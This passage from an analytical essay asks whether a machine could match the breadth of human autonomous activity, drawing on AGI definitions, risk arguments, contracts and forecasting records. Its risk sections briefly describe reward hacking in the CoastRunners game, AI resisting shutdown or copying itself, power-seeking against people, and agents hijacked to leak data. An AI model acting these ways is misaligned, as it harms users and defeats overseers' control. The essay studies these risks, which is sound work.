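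Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some extent, but argued that a brain, like Turing's universal machine, could in principle learn anything computable if it had enough time, memory and data. His examples were chess and airliners, which people invented although evolution had not prepared them for either. LeCun answered that a person with endless pens and paper could compute anything, but far too slowly for most purposes. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran similarly wrote on Daily Nous that a universal machine usually runs much more slowly than the machine it imitates, and that this might make it much less intelligent.

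LeCun thought the disagreement was largely about vocabulary, and for this question he was right. Almost all of the rules in his calculation are random lists of answers that nobody would want to follow, and a machine could match the woman without following them. If people are specialised, the machine would have less to match than the word "general" suggests.

It may not be an easier one, though. Hans Moravec observed in 1988 that machines need relatively little computation for high-level reasoning and a great deal for basic perception. People evolved to be especially good at seeing, moving and understanding one another, which are the abilities needed to get a struggling child into a bath.

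### Agency as something other people grant

A different doubt concerns the word "agent". In *Agents without Agency*, Timaite and Castelle (2025) draw on sociology and anthropology to argue that agency is a status people give to one another, not a property of an individual, and that it depends on who is accountable to whom. On this view, examining a language model by itself cannot show how much agency it has.

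Timaite and Castelle use a theory that divides agency into flexibility and accountability. Flexibility means controlling one's behaviour, designing it to achieve something and anticipating how others will react. Accountability means being open to praise or blame, having a right to act and having duties. They compared six definitions from the mid-1990s, including Franklin and Graesser's. All six covered control and design, but only one included any element of accountability. They make a similar criticism of Morris and colleagues, who relate autonomy to how much control people keep but still treat full autonomy as something a system could attain by itself.

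They suggest three questions for anyone who uses an AI agent. Would you blame it for a failure? Would you hold it answerable for what it did? Would you give it a present and expect one in return? If these questions sound absurd, they argue, the system is not yet an agent in the sense that matters between people. They also suspect that companies benefit from the word, because calling a program an agent can shift the blame for its mistakes away from whoever made it.

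This is right about much of the woman's week. She can serve on a jury, consent to her son's operation and sign a lease because other people recognise her as someone who may do these things and must answer for them. No improvement in a machine's abilities would let it vote. If we include such activities, whether a machine can match her depends partly on law and custom. California, for example, has already both granted and withdrawn permission for self-driving cars to operate.

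But the argument does not apply to everything people call agency. A household robot might hear water dripping while everyone is out, find the split hose and turn off the supply. That would keep the floor dry whether or not anybody would blame the robot for failing. Timaite and Castelle count this ability as flexibility, and researchers can measure it without settling who is accountable. Their question about blaming a model also sounds less odd than it did in 2025. They thought such blame was pointless partly because a model could not keep learning, but an agent with a lasting memory can record a complaint and act differently next time.

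So the objection divides the question into whether a machine could do what the woman does, which is mostly a matter of engineering, and whether the people around it would allow it to.

### Clear cases and mixed ones

Many useful words have no exact boundary. Nobody can say how many hairs a man must lose to become bald, but some men are clearly bald and others clearly are not. Chen and colleagues make the same point about intelligence, using the example of a person and a pocket calculator. The question here is whether any machine could ever be a clear case of matching the breadth of human activity. A thermostat clearly does not match it. If a machine ran a household, held a job and brought up a child for ten years with no more help than most parents get, nobody would need an exact threshold to recognise that it had.

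Today's AI systems are hard to compare with people because they are better at some activities and worse at others. Suppose a machine scores 90 on paperwork and 30 on childcare, while a person scores 60 and 80. If both activities count equally, the person wins by 70 to 60. If paperwork counts for four-fifths of the total, the machine wins by 78 to 64. Anyone can get the verdict they prefer by choosing the weights, which is much of what happened in September 2026. But if the machine improved to 90 and 85, it would win under every weighting. Disagreement about which activities matter most therefore makes it hard to say whether today's models match people, but we could still recognise a machine that did at least as well as people at every activity.

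For mixed cases, a profile is more informative than a verdict. Morris, Dan Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose measuring how far a model is above or below people at each task:

*z* = (model's score − human average) / human standard deviation

The standard deviation describes how widely people's scores vary. On a mathematics test, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.20, against an average of 6.24 and a standard deviation of 3.5 among people, so *z* was 1.99. On a test of visual reasoning, *z* was −1.02, which is below the human average. The spread of the *z* values gives a "jaggedness index", which is 1.50 for this model. For its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, the values were 2.29 and 0.47, and the index fell to 0.91. Two tests are too few to describe a model, and Morris and colleagues offer them only as an illustration. The index also measures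 evenness, not ability, so a machine that did equally badly on every test would score zero.

Others have broken the term AGI into parts. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) takes its letters to stand for autonomy, generality and intelligence, and says that only people have so far combined all three at a high level. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a list of human cognitive abilities to test separately, because existing tests miss many of them and seldom compare machines with people properly. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) praises the scale by Morris and colleagues for stating exactly what part autonomy plays, but warns that there is no agreed procedure for changing its levels or tests.

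The same approach works for the woman's week. Someone who wants a definite question has to make about five choices:

| Choice | One possible answer |
|---|---|
| Which activities? | Everything in the table of hours, including physical work, except what the law reserves for people |
| How well? | As well as the median parent of a six-year-old |
| With how much help? | No more than she gets from relatives, tradespeople and officials |
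| For how long? | Two years |
| Who sets the goals? | People set them at the start, and the machine may revise them |

Other answers would lead to other questions, but each question would still be definite enough to test against evidence. The last choice is the hardest, because a machine that gives up a goal may have reconsidered it or may have malfunctioned, and an observer can tell which only by judging whether its reasons were good. People face the same problem when a friend suddenly leaves a well-paid job.

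## Does anything practical depend on the answer?

An answer to this question has practical value only if somebody would act differently because of it. Suppose a bank has to decide whether OpenAI's dots may spend more than $500 of a customer's money without asking. The right rule depends on how often this year's dots make mistakes, not on whether any machine will ever match the breadth of autonomous human activity. People who set the question aside on practical grounds think most decisions about AI are like the bank's.

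### Harm comes in degrees

A machine can do damage without being much like a person. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) therefore treats agency as a matter of degree and lists four characteristics that tend to increase it, especially in combination. It gives the example of a literature review, which a person can compile with a search engine or hand over to a more agentic system.

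| Characteristic | What it measures | Search engine | Agent given only the topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecification | How far the system can reach a goal without instructions on how to do it | The user chooses every query | The agent decides what to look for |
| Directness of impact | How far it affects the world with no person in between | The user reads the papers and writes the review | The agent reads and writes alone |
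| Goal-directedness | How far it acts as if built to achieve a measurable objective | It finds pages that match a query | It works towards a finished review |
| Long-term planning | How far its decisions depend on one another over time | Each query stands alone | Each search builds on earlier ones |

Even systems that rank low on these scales can cause harm. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that a single rent-setting algorithm may have contributed significantly to rising rents across the United States. They also describe a program trained to maximise its score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners. It left the course and circled endlessly, earning a high score without finishing the race. A program that managed a hospital's waiting list might similarly meet its target without serving patients well, and the hospital would need to guard against that even if the program could do nothing else.

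Chan and colleagues suggest that society might agree to bar systems above a certain level of agency from areas such as energy, finance or health care. A regulator could set that level without knowing whether any machine will ever reach the top of the scale.

Timaite and Castelle, who see agency as a status that people grant, reject the idea of "increasing agency" and suspect that it helps companies escape blame. Chan and colleagues had anticipated this worry, and point out that an employer can be liable for negligently hiring someone who then causes harm, even though the employee is plainly an agent. The same principle could make a company liable for harm its software causes, whether or not the software is called an agent.

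A more serious difficulty is that harm may not rise smoothly. Switching a system off is a good remedy for almost any fault until the system can prevent the shutdown. A regulator who watched small harms grow a little every year might get no warning of that change, and would have to think about more capable machines to prepare for it. But a machine could learn to copy itself to another computer without learning to comfort a child, so regulators can prepare for this danger without knowing whether machines can match the full range of human activity.

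### Effects matter more than resemblance

In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Holden Karnofsky defined "transformative AI" by its effect on the world, as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. He was helping the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy decide what to fund, and he wanted to avoid arguments about whether machines would have consciousness or emotions. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) finds an earlier example of this attitude in Herbert Simon, who expected machines to be able to replace people in any function of an organisation but discussed the prospect in purely economic terms.

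Karnofsky also gave a more detailed definition, which a system can meet in any of three ways:

- It could do everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing a technology that drives such a transition.
- It could do the work that made up most full-time jobs, or more than half of all wages, in 2016, at about the cost of employing people.
- It could itself be the main driver of the transition, as a surveillance system or an autonomous weapon might be.

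Only the route through jobs requires anything like human breadth, and even that leaves out unpaid work.

Suppose a program can do only materials chemistry. It reads papers, proposes compounds, designs experiments and sends instructions to an automated laboratory. It cannot drive, look after anyone or dispute a parking fine, so it would score about 2 for generality on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale, the same as a Waymo car. It then discovers a cheap material that conducts electricity without loss at room temperature, and a way to manufacture it. If motors and power grids made with the material change life as much as the steam engine did, the program is transformative AI, although it can do almost nothing that the woman does.

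Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, gave a numerical version of the definition in an interview, *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Filan, 2021). She said that transformative AI would make economic growth ten times faster. The world economy was doubling about every 25 years, or growing by 2.8 per cent a year. It would instead double every two and a half years, or grow by 32 per cent a year. After 25 years, it would be about a thousand times as large, rather than twice as large.

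The chemistry program would struggle to do that alone. Suppose it takes two years to discover a new material and eight more to bring it into wide use by testing it, building factories and winning over buyers. If the program finds the material in a day, the process still takes eight years. To make the whole process ten times faster, machines would also have to help with testing, building and selling, and their tasks would start to resemble the range of things people do.

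Cotra ran into the same problem. Her definition avoids comparing the system with a person, but she needed that comparison to make a forecast. She told Filan that a system far less capable than a human on many dimensions would probably not be transformative if somebody trained it today. Her reference point was a "virtual human", which could do whatever a person can do in a remote job, about as well and as cheaply. She expected the real system to lack some of these abilities and to be superhuman at other things.

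The term "transformative AI" is also vague. *Defining and Unpacking Transformative AI* (2019) criticises its inconsistent use, since some people apply it to changes on the scale of electricity or the internal combustion engine, and others to far more drastic ones. People who adopt the term to avoid arguing about what counts as AGI may end up arguing about what counts as transformative. Effects are still the better guide for most public decisions, because a government facing a tenfold rise in growth has to respond whether or not the machines behind it can do everyday tasks such as changing a nappy.

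### How much breadth does danger require?

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, examines the fear that people will lose control of AI systems and never regain it. The systems that worry him have three properties:

- **Advanced capability.** They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring great power, such as scientific research, hacking, persuasion or military strategy.
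- **Agentic planning.** They make plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world, and carry them out.
- **Strategic awareness.** Their model of the world is good enough to show what they would gain from having power over people.

AlphaGo plans, but it has no strategic awareness because its model covers only a Go board. A language model that writes an excellent business plan on request is not necessarily an agentic planner, because it may not be using the plan to achieve anything. A system with all three properties could see that money, computing power and freedom from interference would help with almost any objective. If its objective differed from what people wanted, it would have a reason to work against them.

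Joseph Carlsmith says that such a system need not be "human-level AI" or AGI. It could be very bad at housework, for example. He put the chance that systems of this kind would become feasible by 2070 at 65 per cent, and the chance of an existential catastrophe from them at about 5 per cent, which implies roughly 8 per cent if they become feasible. In 2022 he raised the overall estimate to more than 10 per cent. He did not need to estimate the probability that a machine would match the breadth of human activity to reach these figures.

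However, he set his conditions low on purpose. Some systems that meet them might not be very threatening, and his own preferred threshold is much higher: the level of automation at which unaided machines do roughly any task better and more cheaply than human workers. The higher threshold is worth taking seriously because, to keep power over people for long, machines would have to keep power stations running and replace broken chips, or persuade people to do it for them. Breadth may therefore matter little to whether the trouble starts but a good deal to whether it becomes permanent. But many different machines could supply that breadth between them, so even a permanent loss of control would not require one machine that can do the full range of things an adult can.

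### Does anybody need such a machine?

Daniel Dennett thought that engineers could build an artificial person but that it would be a waste of effort. In Edge's *Is Superintelligence Impossible?*, he calls conscious AI "possible in principle" but predicts that we will never see it, partly because the world already has plenty of conscious agents. He made the same point to Big Think with the example of a robotic bird that weighs a few ounces, catches flies and lands on a twig. We already have plenty of birds, and building a robotic one would cost far more than sending people to the moon and teach us little that we could not learn by studying flight and navigation separately.

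In *Will AI Achieve Consciousness?*, Dennett (2019) argued that we should make something more like an oracle, with no fear of death and no "distracting loves and hates". He also said in Big Think's *AI is evolving on its own. Does that make it dangerous?* that "we're much better off with tools than with colleagues". He saw no reason to give a tool a drive to exist and to beat others, because such a drive adds nothing to the tool's competence.

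The comparison with birds fails because many people would pay for help with an ageing parent, while hardly anyone would pay for an artificial sparrow. Even with billions of people in the world, the woman cannot find one who is free on Wednesday mornings to drive her father to the hospital at a price she can afford. Dennett was mainly arguing against machines with consciousness and human motives, and a machine might do the driving and waiting without either.

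Dan Bruiger's *The Value Alignment Problem* (2021) summarises a different case, which the engineer Eric Drexler made in 2019. Drexler proposed "comprehensive AI services", a large pool of systems that each perform a bounded task on demand. One of the services would be developing new services, so the pool could come to cover any task without containing a general agent. Bruiger gives the example of a household that could buy either an automatic coffee maker or a robot that operates an ordinary coffee maker along with everything else in the kitchen. If the household only wants coffee, the robot has no obvious advantage.

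Companies now sell general agents, which makes it possible to check these predictions. Bruiger lists five common assumptions about advanced AI that Drexler rejected. OpenAI's dots fit some of those assumptions.

| Common assumption | Drexler's alternative | OpenAI's dots |
|---|---|---|
| Exists as an individual | A system of coordinated parts | Mixed: each has its own memory and computer but relies on thousands of outside apps |
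| Learns from its own experience | Learns from pooled training data | Mixed: training supplies the skills, and notes record what happens with one user |
| Develops by modifying itself | Developers build and update it | As Drexler expected |
| Exists continuously | Runs on demand | Mixed: it runs scheduled checks between conversations |
| Pursues goals in the world | Performs specific tasks | Mostly the common assumption: it can take on lasting responsibilities, which the user sets |

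Drexler was right that developers could offer a wide range of abilities without a machine that rewrites itself, but he seems to have underrated how much people dislike coordinating services. If email, refunds and the calendar each have a separate program, somebody has to notice that a job needs doing, choose the program and carry information between programs. That coordination is much of the work of running a household. A dot sells because it takes over some of this work. As a machine takes over more of it, the machine comes closer to choosing among a person's activities.

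The comparison also supports Dennett fairly well. Buyers want breadth and initiative, but nothing in the way dots are sold suggests that buyers want an assistant with ambitions of its own. The market therefore gives us reason to expect machines that can do more and more of what the woman can do, but hardly any reason to expect one that decides its own purpose in life.

Four years before his article on oracles, Dennett warned of a nearer danger in Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015). He feared that people would take a series of individually sensible steps that end in handing control of their affairs to artificial agents that cannot think. Nobody would do long division by hand when a calculator is available, and few people now read maps. Approving all of a dot's forms without reading them is another such step, and it would be just as unwise if human-scale autonomy proved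 impossible.

### The case for not building it

Other researchers skip the question of whether a fully autonomous machine is possible and argue that nobody should make one. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) ranks systems by how much of a program's operation a model controls. At the lowest level, the program prints what the model writes. At successive levels above that, the model chooses between two paths, picks which tool to use, and decides whether to continue or stop. At the top level, the only one the paper calls fully autonomous, the model writes and runs new code, beyond any limits that people set in advance.

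Mitchell and colleagues examined how giving up control affects the values that companies and researchers cite when promoting agents, such as accuracy, efficiency and safety. They found both benefits and risks for some of these values. An agent that could guide a blind person down a busy staircase would be more useful if it needed less instruction. But while an inaccurate model that only answers questions gives a wrong answer, one that takes many steps can compound its mistakes. An outsider might also hijack an agent to send out private information, which could damage the user's reputation or finances. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that the risks to people grow with the control they give up, and prefer semi-autonomous systems that leave some control with a person.

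Their scale measures control over a program but not what the program is connected to. A model that writes and runs any code on an isolated computer may be less dangerous than one that only chooses which of two valves to open in a chemical plant. Their advice is best read as applying to systems that can act on the world, where the freedom to write new code makes it hard to foresee what they will do.

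Full autonomy in this sense is also much narrower than human-scale autonomy. A program that rewrote its own code to run a greenhouse would be fully autonomous even if it could do nothing else. Mitchell and colleagues can therefore make their case without taking a view on whether a machine could match the woman's week.

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose an alternative to building agents. They note that companies want systems that can plan and act across almost all the tasks humans perform, and that nobody yet knows how to give such a system goals that reliably avoid unwanted behaviour. Their "Scientist AI" would have no goals in the world. One part would generate theories that explain the data, and another would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities.

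Such a system could help researchers find medicines and check the actions of agents. Suppose an agent proposes to pay an invoice, and the Scientist AI estimates a 3 per cent chance that the payment would cause serious harm, perhaps because the invoice looks forged. If the owner has set the limit at 1 per cent, a fixed rule blocks the payment. The Scientist AI only estimates the risk, without trying to protect anyone's money.

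Somebody could turn the system into an agent with a few lines of code. A program could query it for the action most likely to make money, carry out that action, feed back the result and repeat, much as an ordinary program turns a language model into an agent that claims refunds. Bengio and colleagues propose ways to keep goals from emerging inside the system, such as having it make predictions about an imagined world in which it does not exist. These would not stop a person from adding a goal from outside, so a rule about how people may use the system would still be necessary.

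Bengio and colleagues concede that many human tasks require agency. An oracle can explain how to calm a frightened child but cannot calm the child itself. Adopting their proposal in full means giving up a machine that could do everything the woman does in her week, but they think the safety is worth it.

Critics of full autonomy have not set the question aside completely, because a case against building something presupposes that building it may be possible. They do not have to assume that it is possible, though. Bengio and colleagues appeal to the precautionary principle, which calls for caution when a danger is severe and its probability unknown. That is a sound reason to act before the question is answered, as long as the probability is not negligible and the burden of the precautions is proportionate to the danger.

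### Is the question a distraction?

Some critics think that asking about human-like machines does harm by drawing money and attention away from better questions. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues reject AGI as the goal of AI research partly because, in Timaite and Castelle's summary, the concepts of intelligence and generality are both contested. A laboratory that aims at generality can put off saying whom its work is for, whereas one that aims to detect a particular cancer earlier can tell whether it is succeeding and can learn from patients whether they want what it is making.

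Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan made a related argument in *AGI is not a milestone* (2025). They contrasted AGI with a nuclear explosion, which is a milestone because everyone can see that it has happened and it immediately changes what a country can do. They argued that no particular level of AI ability would have sudden effects, because businesses take years or decades to reorganise around a new technology. An announcement that AGI had arrived would therefore give a company or a government nothing to act on. Events in September 2026 support their argument, since OpenAI's president welcomed the world to the AGI era and dental practices did not have to change their plans that week.

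Kapoor and Narayanan developed this position with Rishi Bommasani in "The missing quadrant in responses to AI" (November 2026). The three researchers call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on those abilities. They want governments to reform institutions and make society more resilient, which they consider the most neglected defence against AI's risks. For example, a hospital that can keep working when its computers fail is better protected against an attack by a teenager, a foreign army or a machine.

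Kapoor and Narayanan's argument is weakest for the kind of machine this question is about. Most technologies do not fit the jobs people already do, so organisations have to change to use them. When factories replaced steam engines with electric motors, they had to rearrange the machinery to get the full benefit. A machine with an adult's range could take over a vacant job as a new employee does, learning the office's habits and asking colleagues when it was unsure, so the dental practice would not have to reorganise anything. Law, liability and distrust would still slow its adoption, as they do with self-driving cars, but much of the delay that Kapoor and Narayanan rely on might disappear. The time available for their reforms therefore depends partly on whether such a machine is coming.

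Someone can reasonably reject AGI as a research goal and still want to know what machines will be able to do, because people may need to prepare for capabilities they would not choose to pursue.

### Contracts, laws and pensions

For several years, a lot of money depended on whether OpenAI had built AGI. Microsoft invested billions in the company in return for rights to its technology, but the original agreement excluded AGI from those rights and let OpenAI's board decide when the company had built it. In October 2025 the two companies changed the terms so that a panel of independent experts would have to verify any claim by OpenAI to have built AGI. OpenAI would continue to share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified such a claim. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models until 2032, including any models that qualified as AGI.

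In April 2026 the companies changed the agreement again. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft now run until 2030, up to a fixed total, and no longer depend on how far its technology has progressed. The question mattered while the contract referred to it, but the companies found it easier to replace that reference with a fixed date than to rely on an answer.

Legislators cannot always set the question aside. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not become law. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and would pause the development of advanced AI. Nick Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. A machine that met this definition would have at least an adult's breadth of thought,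 so the bill mainly targets a kind of machine whose possibility is disputed.

If superintelligence is impossible, banning it does no harm, but banning its precursors means giving up useful systems to prevent something that could never happen. If it is possible and as dangerous as the bill's sponsors believe, the ban on precursors matters most, because acting only after somebody has built a superintelligence would be too late. Nobody can therefore make a good decision about how much the precursor ban should cover without some view about what is possible. The magazine Reason objected in November 2026 that the ban would criminalise today's AI. That same month Casar gave priority to a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI. Inspectors could look for that activity without deciding whether a machine was superintelligent, but they would still have to distinguish it from the ordinary use of AI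 to write code.

Charities that plan decades ahead face a similar choice. Cotra told Filan that Open Philanthropy's spending depended heavily on whether transformative AI could plausibly arrive within 10 to 20 years. If it could, it made sense to work with existing machine-learning researchers. If it could not plausibly arrive within 30 years, slower projects would have been more attractive, such as working with high-school students or teaching careful reasoning widely, to reach people whose children might become AI researchers.

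The answer also matters to everybody else because it affects how pensions are funded. The woman is forty and might retire in 2053. Suppose that wages make up 60 per cent of her country's income and that a 12 per cent tax on wages pays for pensions. The tax then raises 7.2 per cent of national income. If machines took over so much work that wages fell to 30 per cent of income, it would raise only 3.6 per cent, and the economy would have to double for the tax to raise as much money as before. Whether a government starts taxing something other than wages therefore depends on whether it expects such a fall.

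It also matters which abilities the machines have. Machines that could do only office work would reduce revenue from taxes on wages and leave the country just as short of people to bathe and feed its elderly. Machines that could also do physical care would ease that shortage. A health ministry deciding how many nurses to train for the 2040s needs to know whether machines will be able to do the parts of the woman's week that current tests don't cover.

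Her own decision about the bookkeeping course is easier. The course takes two years, and she can look at what agents already do with a practice's accounts and change her mind if they improve faster than she expected. Long-range questions matter most for decisions that take decades to bring benefits and are hard to reverse.

Even then, a planner needs a probability more than a yes or a no. Suppose a reserve fund would cost $2 billion and would prevent a loss of $20 billion if machines took over most paid work before 2053. The fund is worth having if the chance of that happening is above 10 per cent. If ministers' estimates all fall on the same side of that figure, such as 30 to 90 per cent or 1 to 5 per cent, they can decide without settling their differences. They need a better forecast if their estimates run from 2 to 60 per cent.

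## Can the answer be forecast?

Some people set the question aside because they think nobody can predict the answer, and the history of AI gives them good reason to think so. Herbert Simon forecast that machines would be able to do "any work a man can do" within twenty years. The website AGIRecord attributes the sentence to his 1965 book *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management*, while Melanie Mitchell's *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) dates it to 1960. His deadline was therefore 1980 or 1985, and no machine in either year could have done the woman's job or the other things she does in a week.

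Simon and Allen Newell, who knew the machines of their day as well as anybody did, had made a similar forecast in 1957. In a speech quoted by Conversable Economist (2020), they expected that "in a visible future" the range of problems machines could handle would be "coextensive" with the range to which people had applied their minds. Open Philanthropy (2016) suggests that early researchers were optimistic partly because many of them expected to find out within a few years how people think, after which a machine could do the same.

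### Ninety-five predicted dates

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, examined 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for a machine with roughly human mental abilities. Armstrong reduced each to a single year, taking the midpoint if the forecaster had given a range.

Gaps of fifty years between the predicted dates were common. About a third of the dates fell 16 to 25 years after the forecast was made, regardless of the decade. Armstrong and Sotala also tested a popular joke that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying. The data did not support it. Of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy, only 12 gave a date within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

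Armstrong and Sotala's best-known finding was that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains that this finding rested on a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala accept this. They had misread a column recording whether a prediction relied on expert authority, thinking it showed whether the forecaster was an expert. Some people, including the inventor Ray Kurzweil, were counted as both experts and non-experts.

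Armstrong then sorted the forecasters by occupation. AGI researchers put 54 per cent of their dates 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 47 per cent for futurists, 27 per cent for other AI researchers and 13 per cent for everyone else. Half of the dates in that last group were more than 75 years away. These differences don't show which group is right, since people who expect AGI soon are more likely to choose a career working on it.

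Even experts will probably forecast this poorly. Armstrong and Sotala point out that experts judge best when they face the same kind of problem repeatedly and quickly learn whether they were right. A weather forecaster finds out the next morning, but someone predicting when a machine will first match an adult's range of activity gets one attempt and may not live to see the result.

Armstrong and Sotala distinguish "grind", which requires known kinds of work, from insight, which requires an idea nobody has had yet. A project manager can estimate how long a video game will take to build, but mathematicians seldom predict when somebody will solve a famous problem. Armstrong and Sotala's example was the Riemann hypothesis, a nineteenth-century conjecture. Anyone who extrapolates from faster chips to human-level AI assumes that only grind remains.

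### Why forecasters were too optimistic

Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, describes a repeating cycle in which a breakthrough leads researchers to promise much more, governments and companies invest, progress stalls, and the money disappears. When she finished her doctorate in 1990, during a slump, people advised her to leave "artificial intelligence" off her job applications. More recently, several carmakers promised self-driving cars by 2020 and missed the date.

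She blames four mistaken assumptions. Forecasters treat success at a narrow task as a step towards general intelligence, which Stuart Dreyfus compared to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. They expect tasks that are easy for people, such as walking down a crowded pavement, to be easy for machines. They are misled by their own vocabulary, because a high score on a "reading comprehension" test sounds like more than it is. And they assume that intelligence is all in the brain, so a machine doesn't need a body.

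Each of these assumptions would make a forecast of when machines will match human breadth too early. But Mitchell's examples of technologies that had proved unexpectedly hard were self-driving cars, housekeeping robots and conversational companions. ChatGPT appeared the year after she wrote, and Waymo's cars now drive without a human driver. Only the housekeeping robot still looks as difficult as she thought.

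### Forecasts that came too late

The list of failed predictions is skewed towards optimistic ones. A prediction that the machine would arrive by 1985 failed when that year passed without it, whereas a prediction that it will never arrive can be proved wrong only by building it. Armstrong and Sotala found 15 predictions whose date had already passed, and all 15 were too optimistic, which was inevitable because the machine had not been built. A prediction made in 1980 that it would arrive in 2080 has not yet been tested.

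Narrower claims offer a fairer comparison, and pessimists have been wrong about some of these too. Armstrong and Sotala quote a Boeing engineer who believed that nobody would ever build a plane with room for more than ten people. Descartes thought no machine could reply appropriately to whatever people said to it. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) includes Dreyfus's criticism among its case studies. Dreyfus was right about programs built from written rules but wrong about what other programs could do.

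The most striking case comes from mathematics. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave even odds that by about 2050 AI would be able to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. A proof found with AI settled one of those problems, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026. The researchers may have made the reverse of the mistake Mitchell describes, by assuming that what is hard for people must be hard for machines. The proof also makes it harder to distinguish grind from insight, because a laboratory may now be able to get some insights by running more computers.

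Even forecasts made a few months ahead have been wrong, some too high and others too low. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt (2025) recalled in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* reasonable arguments that the best models would have a time horizon of eight hours by then. GPT-5's was little more than two. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours, with an 80 per cent chance of less than about 40. By March she thought her forecast was much too conservative, and by November the best models had reached about a working week.

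This record is a good reason to distrust anyone who offers a precise date, but no reason to think the true date is later than people say.

### Two questions, 69 years apart

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in the autumn of 2023, all of whom had recently published at one of six leading AI venues. The survey asked some of them to forecast when "unaided machines" would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others when this would be true of every occupation. It told both groups to consider only feasibility, not adoption, and to ignore jobs in which being human is an advantage in itself, such as jury service.

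Each researcher linked three dates with three probabilities. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves.

| | 10 per cent chance by | 50 per cent chance by | 50 per cent date in the 2022 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task | 2027 | 2047 | 2060 |
| Every occupation | 2037 | 2116 | 2164 |

An occupation such as surgery is a collection of tasks, or perhaps one complicated task. If machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, they could presumably do every occupation too. Yet the median forecast dates for tasks and for occupations are 69 years apart, and the 2016 and 2022 surveys showed a similar gap.

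Grace and colleagues say they do not know why. One possible reason is that the occupation question followed questions about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and a request to name a job that machines would take over last. People who have just pictured a surgeon at work may think of difficulties that the words "every task" do not bring to mind. Some may also have included physical work only when they thought about jobs, or have answered about adoption despite the instructions. Only the task question told them to assume that no disaster would interrupt science.

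Another difference in wording affected the forecasts. Half of the researchers estimated the date by which a given probability would be reached, while the other half estimated the probability for a given date. For the task question, the median was 17 years away with the first method and 34 years away with the second.

These results suggest that people have no stable estimate of when machines will match human breadth. Breadth depends on the hardest tasks, so a person who thinks of typical ones will give too early a date. If asked when a machine could do everything on the woman's calendar, most people would picture forms and shopping. But if asked when it could take her place as a mother, they would picture her son crying at night, although her calendar includes that too.

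Thinking of hard cases helps only if people can tell which cases are hard. The researchers most often chose computer and mathematical jobs as the last that machines would take over, but AI has since advanced fastest in those fields.

Neither question quite matches human-scale autonomy. A thousand separate machines, each doing one job, could satisfy both definitions even if none of them could both run a household and hold a job. But the definitions are also stricter in one way, because they require machines to outperform all human workers, while a machine could match the woman by being an average bookkeeper and a decent cook.

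### Forecasts in November 2026

Expert opinion can change quickly. The median forecast for when machines could do every task shifted by only one year between 2016 and 2022, then moved 13 years closer between 2022 and 2023. The researchers surveyed in 2023 had not seen any of the agents people use today.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028, assuming that nobody deliberately slows development. All six belong to the AI Futures Project, which published the *AI 2027* scenario of rapid progress, and there is no reason to expect their views to be typical of AI researchers. Their forecast also covers only white-collar work, so it excludes physical tasks such as bathing a child.

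Lifland and colleagues rely mainly on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculate from this that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, they had put the chance of such a speed-up by November at less than 4 per cent, even in the most aggressive version of their model.

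They responded by moving their dates forward, which is reasonable because the surprise was in that direction. But the surprise should also reduce everyone's confidence in the model, and Lifland and colleagues could not settle on an explanation of where it had gone wrong. Outsiders also cannot check much of the evidence. METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the material METR had found most informative, and that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

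People who accept METR's estimate still disagree about what comes next. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that if the acceleration compounds, with each improved AI speeding up work on the next, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, also expects AI to take over AI research sooner than he used to, but thinks a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow progress. The doubling in speed happened without such a shortage, but he thinks this rules out only the strongest version of that worry.

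### Projecting the time horizon

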